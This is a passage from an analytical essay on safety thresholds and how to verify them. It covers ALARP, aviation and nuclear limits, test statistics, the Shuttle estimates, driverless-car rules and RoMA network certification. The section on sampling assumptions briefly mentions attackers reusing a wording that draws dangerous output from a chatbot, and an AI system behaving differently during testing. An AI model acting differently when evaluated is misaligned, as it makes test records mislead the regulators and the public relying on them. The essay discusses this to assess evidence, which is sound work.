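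Van Dantzig also compared the cost of safety with the losses it prevents, but he stopped where the two were equal. ALARP requires operators to go further, which gives the people exposed to a risk some protection against mistakes in the calculation. ALARP also adapts as technology improves. If the price of the safety system falls from £60 million to £1 million, the operator can no longer refuse it, even though the plant still meets every fixed limit. This answers part of Fischhoff's objection that the acceptable risk depends on the available alternatives.

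However, ALARP by itself could permit very high risks wherever safety is expensive. HSE's upper limits prevent this. The lower limit saves inspectors from spending time on risks below 1 in a million, but a lower limit is not essential. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of America's large dams, now applies ALARP to risks of any size, according to guidelines that Zamalloa-Chion quotes.

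The main drawback of this flexibility is inconsistency. Two inspectors can disagree about whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, and an operator with good lawyers may get a better result. A fixed number such as $10^{-9}$ leaves less room to negotiate the standard, although the 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer can still avoid it by assigning a failure to a lower severity class.

### Past performance, comparison and cost

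The aviation threshold depends mainly on past performance. If severe accidents in the 1960s had happened once in 100,000 hours instead of once in a million, the same three steps would have produced $10^{-8}$. The American nuclear goals are based on comparison with other risks, and would be stricter in a country where fewer people die in accidents. The British limits also came from comparison, but between those limits the required level of safety depends on cost.

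These methods can give quite different answers for the same activity. Suppose a passenger flies 20 hours a year on aircraft whose systems cause fatal accidents at the Concorde-era allowance of $10^{-7}$ per hour, and that these accidents kill everyone on board. The passenger's yearly risk is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, four times what the NRC's goal for prompt death would allow. A pilot who flew 800 hours a year at the overall accident rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour would face a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000, just inside the British limit for workers. Flying in the 1960s would therefore have been too dangerous for passengers under the NRC's goal but tolerable for pilots under the British limit, at least if the airlines had already made every reasonable improvement.

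Similar numbers can measure very different risks. A large release once in 100,000 years equals about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, almost exactly the aviation threshold. But the nuclear figure covers everything that can go wrong at a power station, while the aviation figure covers one failure condition out of an assumed 100. A large release may also force a whole region to evacuate without killing anyone promptly.

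A regulator who borrows one of these numbers for a new technology therefore has to check whether the reasons for it still apply. Without an accident record, the regulator can't take even the first of the three steps used for Concorde. The regulator can compare the technology with other risks from the start, because that requires only death statistics and a decision about what share to allow. A test based on cost has to wait until someone knows which safety measures work and what they would cost.

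## What evidence can show that a threshold is met

A threshold is useful to a regulator only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. The most direct evidence is a record of tests. A system that fails often is unlikely to get through a long series of tests without failing. For the thresholds used in aviation, the series would be too long to carry out, so engineers also rely on calculation, past experience and judgement.

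### Failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

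After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound requires about 4,600 failure-free trials. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602. One failure raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would need over 50% more trials to show a bound of 1 in 1,000.

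By the same rule, showing that a threshold of $10^{-9}$ per hour is met requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would take 340 years. Even 10,000 airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take a century, and they would be carrying passengers during that time.

Testing can show that some thresholds are met. An emergency system that may fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4 on the IEC's scale, has to pass about 30,000 simulated emergencies. But the SIL 4 limit for a controller that runs continuously is $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, and testing a single machine against that limit would take 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the IEC's standard highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, yet recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely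 high reliability this way.

### Finding and fixing software faults

Programmers fix the faults that testing reveals, but predicting a program's reliability from its rate of improvement helps little, because each remaining fault appears more rarely than the one before. Butler and Finelli showed this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight. Across the six programs, testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last fault alone to appear.

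Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Running the system nearly twelve times as long increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers must run the repaired program for a long time to gain confidence that it hasn't.

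Butler and Finelli identified an exception. If a program receives one input a month in service and testers can try ten a second, they need about 16 days to show a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten hours. This doesn't help with a flight-control program, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Faster computers have since made far more simulated testing possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment correctly recognises a failure. If the people who wrote the checking program misunderstood the specification in the same way as those who wrote the software, the tests could miss the resulting mistake no matter how many were run.

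### What earlier evidence adds

A manufacturer usually knows something about a system before testing it, perhaps from building similar systems or checking parts of the design mathematically. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor uses the knowledge to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then revises the prior using the test results.

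The choice of prior can matter more than the test results. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (Singpurwalla and Lai, 2020) compares several priors for a product that has passed every test so far. Suppose the product has passed 1,000 tests. An assessor who considered every possible number of successes equally likely before testing would put the chance of it passing all of the first million at 0.1%. An assessor who gave a 50% probability to the product never failing before testing began would put that chance at 99.9%.

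Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers can justify a strong enough prior for very low thresholds. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees $t$ hours without a failure should expect an even chance of a failure in the next $t$ hours. Success on past projects is also weak evidence. If a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their targets, an assessor who started with no opinion of the method should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses its target. Usually nobody knows whether the earlier systems met theirs.

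Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the assessor. Instead of a full prior, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $1-x$ that a system fails on no more than a fraction $y$ of demands. At worst, the system fails at exactly the rate $y$ if the assessor is right and on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

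$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy$$

With 99% confidence that a system meets a limit of 0.0005, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.0105, which is 21 times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. But Bishop and colleagues show that just 50 demands without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.00057, because a system that failed on most demands could not have passed all 50.

This is a large improvement for 50 tests, which by the $3/n$ rule support a bound of only about 6%. Most of it comes from the assessor's 99% confidence, so someone has to justify that number. The worst case also never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, unless the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable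 prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another, so the method is conservative only for the claim being assessed.

The British reactor Sizewell B is an example of what regulators can do when they lack such confidence. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Reviewers then assessed the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of defence. Regulators licensed the reactor, and extensive statistical tests later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure. Relaxing the threshold was defensible, even though it can look like fitting the standard to the evidence, because the plant as a whole still had to meet its safety requirements.

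### Fault trees and common causes

When engineers can't measure a failure probability by testing, they usually calculate it from probabilities that they can measure. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities (an approximation that works when they are small). If several must happen together, the analyst multiplies them.

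Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 10,000 attempts. The calculated frequency of a total blackout is

$$0.1 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-9} \text{ a year}$$

Testers could check each generator with about 30,000 starts, but the generators, like an aircraft's hydraulic pumps, may share a weakness. If contaminated fuel from a common tank stops them both on 1 attempt in 100,000, the blackout frequency is about $10^{-6}$ a year. Testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem, since the fuel accounts for only a tenth of each generator's failures. To show directly that they fail together no more than once in 100 million attempts, the plant would have to start them together 300 million times.

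Butler and Finelli make this argument about software. Designers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output, so that one faulty version can't cause a failure on its own. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the program runs every second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about $10^{-8}$ times an hour. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about $10^{-2}$.

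Versions of a program written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is difficult, and each of two versions gets a tenth of the difficult inputs wrong and every other input right. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 1 in 100 million, but even if the versions' mistakes on the difficult inputs are independent, both fail on 1 input in 100,000. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

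A long test can easily miss such a link. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. An assessor who took that result as proof of independence would claim a failure probability of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, over 300 times too low.

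Using different technologies is a better defence than using different teams, because a circuit can't contain a programming error. But the designers of a software system and a hardware system may still share a mistaken idea of which emergencies can happen. Despite these difficulties, some requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that by 2011 the protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, compared with 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B.

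### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a simple formula. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound,

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose it claims $10^{-9}$, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

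$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the engineers improved the design until the calculation gave $10^{-12}$, the total risk would hardly change. But the same chance of a mistake would make almost no difference to a claimed risk of 10%.

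Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance that a safety analysis is flawed. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Safety engineers probably check their work more carefully, but a long analysis contains many calculations and relies on a model and a theory that may not fit the case.

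The other input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. Many flaws are harmless, and a cautious design may be safe even if the analysis is bad. But this uncertainty doesn't justify the original number. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the second term is below $10^{-9}$ only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below 1 in a million.

A second, independent argument can strengthen the case that a threshold is met. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two teams that share a textbook or a data set may make the same mistake, which would make that chance higher.

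Experience in service also reduces the second term, because a badly flawed design will probably fail early. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis of an aircraft system is flawed, and the system then runs for a million hours without a failure. A flaw that caused a failure every 10,000 hours would almost certainly have caused one by then. The worst remaining case is a flaw that causes about one failure in a million hours, which adds at most $4 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour to the claimed probability. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, it could add $4 \times 10^{-9}$, four times the aviation threshold. A million hours of service can therefore support a very low failure probability only if there are already very good reasons to trust the analysis.

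### The Space Shuttle estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

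The flight record could not have justified the managers' figure. The shuttles had completed 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of failure per flight, at 95% confidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, notes that nobody had large statistical trials to draw on in this case. But Feynman cited a record for other rockets, a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

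NASA's case for the low figure was partly that a vehicle with people on board must have a probability of success very close to 1. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. In a later memoir, he described NASA's failure estimates for individual engine parts, such as 1 in 10 million for a burst pipe. He concluded that someone had chosen these numbers to add up to 1 in 100,000.

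The British officials who certified Concorde also divided a total failure probability among its parts, but they used the results as limits for engineers to meet. It is misleading to report such limits as estimates of how the parts will perform. By the end of the shuttle programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

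### Thresholds that nobody can verify

A threshold can improve a design even if no one can prove that the design meets it. An engineer who must show a calculated failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour can't rely on a single sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours. They have to add other sensors and look for causes that could disable them all. A regulator can also reject a design without waiting for an accident if known component failures alone exceed the threshold, so the calculation is much more useful for finding bad designs than for certifying good ones.

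Littlewood and Strigini agree that a requirement can be meaningful without being testable. They don't consider $10^{-9}$ per hour an unreasonable demand, given how many hours a whole fleet flies. But they also want designers to make the evidence easier to obtain by keeping safety functions simple and separate from everything else. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, likewise recommend limiting the number of interacting parts that a reliability calculation must include.

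British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s went further and barred safety analyses from assuming that software, however good, would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. A designer who needed a lower probability of failure had to add another safety system. Such a rule improves the design without relying on an untestable claim about the software.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that deciding which engineering practices are good enough requires asking how likely the resulting systems are to fail. They therefore disagree with engineers who would stop estimating failure probabilities for design faults because they consider the numbers a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, a worry that the Shuttle estimates support. They also disagree with those who argue that regulators are right to certify software on good practice alone, since nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$ for it. If the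 evidence turns out to justify little confidence, Littlewood and Strigini regard this as "a benefit, not a defect" of asking about probability. That seems right, provided that the certificate states how much of the claim comes from tests and how much from judgement.

### Sampling assumptions and AI

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the system stays the same, that the tests resemble real use, that the trials are independent and that someone notices every failure. All of these assumptions are hard to satisfy for AI systems, whether the trials are miles driven by cars or random inputs to a neural network.

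Deploying a system at scale produces evidence quickly. A million copies of an AI system running day and night accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the public bears the risk while the evidence builds up, and the developer may update the system before the four months are over. The earlier hours then count as evidence only if there is reason to think that the update did not make the system more dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026) report in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover such changes. One of the extensions, however, assumes that the change is an improvement, which is often in doubt.

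People may also start using a system outside the operating domain of its tests, for example by asking a chatbot tested on homework questions for medical advice. Hostile users deliberately search for inputs that produce failures. Suppose a system gives dangerous instructions in response to 1 in 10 million ordinary requests. An attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it, so the failure probability for that attacker may be close to 1. An AI system may also behave differently during testing, in which case even a perfect test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

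Successive trials are also often related. A program that checks a self-driving car's decisions several times a second sees almost the same scene each time, so 50,000 correct checks are not 50,000 independent successes. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier findings that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the conclusion. Failures can also be hard to recognise. If the program makes the car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad find that even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the records count failures without distinguishing needless braking from a missed danger.

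Because of such problems, some developers and regulators are considering safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, supported by several kinds of evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case about whether an AI model could help with cyberattacks. For the conclusion to hold, all seven of its components had to hold. If the components were independent, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the conclusion, and about 99.99% in each to have 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could justify even 99.3%, especially for judgements about future events, but they found that trying to quantify the doubts can still improve the safety case.

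## Thresholds for driverless cars and neural networks

When regulators first approved driverless cars, they had no long accident record for them and no reliable way to calculate how often the software would fail. But they had decades of records for human drivers, so most thresholds for driverless cars start from a comparison with people. The neural networks inside the cars are harder to judge because their behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, often millions of them, which an engineer can't check line by line like ordinary code. Levy and Perl nevertheless proposed in April 2026 that such networks be certified against limits as strict as aviation's.

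### Europe's figure of one in ten million

A footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This limit covers everything that might go wrong with the automated driving, whereas aviation's $10^{-9}$ covers a single failure condition.

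The figure is only indicative. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and may use another measure if they can show the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk". The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and situation. The binding requirement is therefore the comparison with human drivers, which the figure may roughly quantify.

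Human drivers come out fairly close to the figure. Britain has about 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If vehicles average 30 miles an hour, that is

$$5 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per mile} \times 30 \text{ miles an hour} = 1.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

The American rate is about twice as high per mile, or roughly $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A driverless car that just met the European figure would therefore be somewhat safer than the average British driver and about three times as safe as the average American one. But if the assumed average speed is 20 miles an hour, the British figure falls to $10^{-7}$ and the car would be no safer than the average British driver.

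A million driverless vehicles that each ran for 3,000 hours a year at the European limit would kill about 300 people a year. The EU's original rules prevented a fleet of that size by allowing only 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. This cap kept the possible harm small, because 1,500 vehicles that each ran for 4,000 hours a year would complete 6 million hours and cause at most 0.6 expected deaths. It also slowed the collection of evidence. By the $3/n$ rule, a manufacturer needs 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the limit, which would take these vehicles five years.

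The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves. It added technical requirements for parking but left the footnote unchanged. The figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would be a poor guide for parking. If all of the EU's roughly 250 million cars parked themselves, and each spent four minutes a day doing so, that rate would mean about 600 deaths a year in car parks, where vehicles move at little more than walking pace.

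The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had objected to this kind of borrowing in its comments on the draft rules. It warned that relying on old national averages covering several types of vehicle could make car parks less safe, and asked for recent accident data from the same service or area. It also wanted driverless vehicles to be safer than current traffic, because the EU aims to reduce road deaths and matching today's drivers would only preserve the current death rate.

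The rules set requirements besides the death rate. For example, a driverless car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour in town must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres an hour before impact. An inspector can check such requirements on a test track in a day. Failing one test is enough to reject a car before it kills anyone, though passing them all doesn't establish its death rate.

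### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it does not specify a failure probability.

This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such drivers did a tenth of the driving and caused half the deaths, the other drivers would cause half the deaths over nine-tenths of the driving, so their death rate would be 5/9 of the average. With the British figure above, the limit would fall from $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so a regulator would have to estimate their death rate. The EU asks manufacturers to consider data on "competently and carefully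 driven" vehicles too, but only where such data exist.

A verbal standard is useful after an accident. British courts already ask whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and an investigator can ask the same about a car that turned across a cyclist's path. The investigator can't use a limit of $10^{-7}$ to judge whether that turn was acceptable.

The two approaches can also give different results. A driverless car might kill half as many people as careful drivers do, but sometimes hit a pedestrian whom any attentive person would have seen. Such a car is good enough if judged by its overall record, but not if judged by that one accident. The Act refers to a level of safety, which suggests that the overall record should decide whether to allow such cars on the road. However, it leaves assessors to decide how much better than average a careful driver is, and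 two assessors could reach different answers, which was also Bernoulli's complaint about judges.

### The miles needed to prove it

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), they used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

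In 2016 this suggested that road testing could never show whether driverless cars were safe enough before they went on sale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since collected a large amount of data while carrying paying passengers. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that, over 56.7 million miles without a driver, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By September 2025 Waymo had reported 127 million miles and a reduction of about 90%.

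Waymo collected and analysed these data itself, and the result applies only to the cities and roads where its cars drive. But the difference is large, and serious injuries are common enough for tens of millions of miles to be informative.

The same record is weak evidence about deaths. If nobody had died in 127 million miles, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, still twice the human rate. In fact, at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, both after another vehicle hit the car from behind. If both deaths count, the bound rises to about 5 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need about 580 million miles with no further deaths to show that it matches the human rate.

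It is debatable whether Waymo's record should include deaths in crashes that other drivers caused. The human rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo car makes Waymo look worse by comparison. But leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would favour Waymo, unless analysts also left them out of the human record.

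Regulators now have good evidence about injuries from at least one fleet, but they must infer the risk of death from it. The inference is reasonable, because a car that avoids most serious crashes probably avoids most fatal ones. But it could be wrong if the car has a rare fault that appears only in the worst situations, such as on a fast road at night.

### From images to hours

Developers usually measure a neural network's errors per image or per object, but safety engineers need its failure rate per hour. Delseny and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Suppose a network fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where a car might meet an obstacle every minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails 0.001 times an hour. To fail no more than once in 10 million hours in the city, the network could miss at most one obstacle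 in 600 million.

The conversion requires defining the obstacles that the network must recognise. Delseny and colleagues point out that a dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes someone in a wheelchair. If engineers choose test images by that definition, the measured failure rate won't include failures to recognise wheelchair users, however many images the engineers use. Engineers should also count missed pedestrians separately from false alarms, which usually cause only needless braking.

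### How RoMA works

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, but doesn't specify how often they may fail. Levy and Perl want an authority to set that limit, $\delta$, and the range of conditions the test must cover, $\varepsilon$. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to put an upper bound on the network's failure probability. The tools don't need the network's internal numbers, but they do need the confidence it assigns to each possible answer, which the maker of a commercial system may not reveal.

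Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe a test for a single input, such as one photograph:

1. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and make perhaps 1,000 copies, each with small random changes no larger than $\varepsilon$.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these confidences follow a normal curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (the Box-Cox transformation) and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
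4. Calculate how much of the curve lies above a chosen cut-off, such as 60% confidence.

The area above the cut-off is the estimated probability that a random change will make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. The changes represent accidents such as a scratched lens or a bad connection, so the estimate doesn't cover images deliberately designed to fool the network. Levy and Katz leave out less confident mistakes because a system can warn its operator when its confidence is low. A driverless car would have to handle the uncertainty itself, and the certifier would have to check that it does.

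In one of Levy and Katz's examples, 10,000 copies gave an average wrong-answer confidence of 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The cut-off of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. That would be about 400 of the copies, enough for a tester to have counted the failures instead. The curve becomes useful when failures are too rare to count, which is why Levy and Katz prefer it to counting.

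The estimate is also least trustworthy for very small failure probabilities. For a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, the cut-off must be about 6 standard deviations above the average, but the highest value in a sample of 1,000 is usually only a little over 3 above it. The tester must therefore assume that the curve keeps its shape out to nearly twice the distance that the sample covers. Even if that assumption were right, sampling error in the average and standard deviation could make the estimate about five times too high or too low.

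If the assumption is wrong, the error can be much larger. Suppose one random change in 10,000 produces a pattern that the network confidently mistakes for an empty road. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing no such pattern. The values from that sample may fit a normal curve perfectly and give an estimated failure probability of $10^{-9}$, when the true figure is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness of this kind and falsely certify an unsafe system.

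In practice, the confidences are usually not normally distributed. Levy and Katz tested a network on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection. Before rescaling, the network's confidences were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the photographs. With rescaling, the method produced a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. Leaving out the runs without a result could bias an average over all the photographs, because the method may fail on the photographs where the network behaves most strangely.

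The experiments did show that the risk differs between categories of picture. A random change was likely to cause a confident mistake for 2.9% of copies of cat pictures but only 0.6% of copies of truck pictures, a difference that an average would hide. Levy and Katz suggest that a regulator could set a stricter threshold for recognising stop signs than for parking signs.

### Averaging over many inputs

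A certifier needs to know about more than one photograph, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) runs RoMA on a sample of photographs from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages, to bound how far the sample average is likely to be from the true average for the category. The theorem applies whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the samples are independent and the values lie within known limits.

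The test used 100 photographs from each of CIFAR10's ten categories. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, which suggests failure probabilities between 0.09% and 0.48%. However, the allowed margin of error was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the highest of these probabilities. A certifier who included the margin could conclude only that the network fails on no more than about 5% of altered images.

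Even this conclusion depends on assuming that robustness scores fall within a narrow range. Scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with that full range and 100 photographs, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average is too high by more than 0.05. Levy and colleagues reported chances below 0.2% because they assumed a range of only five standard deviations on either side of the average. They estimated that range from their results, so a few photographs missing from the sample could have scores far below it.

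The test also excludes every photograph that the network misclassifies before anyone alters it. This network's overall accuracy was 93.7%, so the 99.5% score leaves out its errors on about 6.3% of ordinary test pictures. A braking system that failed to detect one pedestrian in sixteen in good conditions could still get an excellent score, because the test would only use pedestrians the system had detected. A certifier would have to measure the ordinary error rate separately and add it to the result.

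### Comparison with exact answers

Levy and Perl's main evidence that RoMA is accurate comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared it with a method called Exact Count. Exact Count keeps dividing all possible inputs into regions until it can label each region safe or unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones. It gives the true failure probability but is too slow for large networks, though it finished within 24 hours on six small ones.

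| True failure probability | RoMA's estimate | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

The estimates are all within one percentage point, as Levy and colleagues claim. But RoMA underestimated the network's failure rate in four of the six cases. A regulator using RoMA with a 10% threshold would have approved the network in the first row, which fails 10.6% of the time.

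None of these networks has a failure probability close to an aviation threshold. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as $10^{-9}$, so a method that is always within one point of the truth could still be unable to distinguish a failure probability of one in a billion from one in a thousand. The comparison shows that RoMA can estimate the probability of common failures, which simple counting can also do.

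Levy and colleagues also tested RoMA on five networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. It took between 10 and 16 minutes on each and gave failure probabilities between about 0.8% and 2.8%. Exact Count ran out of time on all five, so nobody knows whether these estimates are right.

Another experiment used two versions of a language model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers changed single letters to imitate typing errors, and the models' confidences failed the test for a normal curve even after rescaling. The estimated scores of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the exact scores of 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl rightly do not treat this as grounds for a formal certificate. Failures were again common, at about 6%, so an estimate from a sample was bound to be fairly close.

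### The samples needed for one in a billion

Levy and Perl explain that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a certificate requires. They mention a threshold of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence but don't work out the number. If $t$ is the margin of error and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, the inequality requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2} = \frac{4.6}{2 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

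The margin can't be larger than $10^{-9}$, because the certifier has to add it to the measured failure probability. Since gRoMA averages over photographs, the certifier would need 2.3 billion billion separate photographs, each with its own set of altered copies. A computer that processed a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years for the originals alone.

The exact bound for failure-free trials, $4.6/n$ at 99% confidence, requires only $4.6 \times 10^{9}$ trials. The same computer would finish them in about 77 minutes, but someone would still have to supply billions of realistic, independent test images.

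The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which results vary as widely as possible. Its margin shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. When failures are very rare, the results hardly vary, and the exact calculation uses this. Levy and Perl admit that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and might lead developers to abandon safe systems. In practice, no developer could ever use these bounds to obtain a certificate for a threshold of $10^{-9}$.

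Theory about how networks learn from data doesn't yet provide an easier way to show that a network meets a failure-probability threshold. Delseny and colleagues discuss a theorem that limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. For a network with a complexity of 100,000 by the theorem's measure, keeping the difference to about $10^{-5}$ would require at least $10^{15}$ training examples. They call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable.

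### The emergency-braking example

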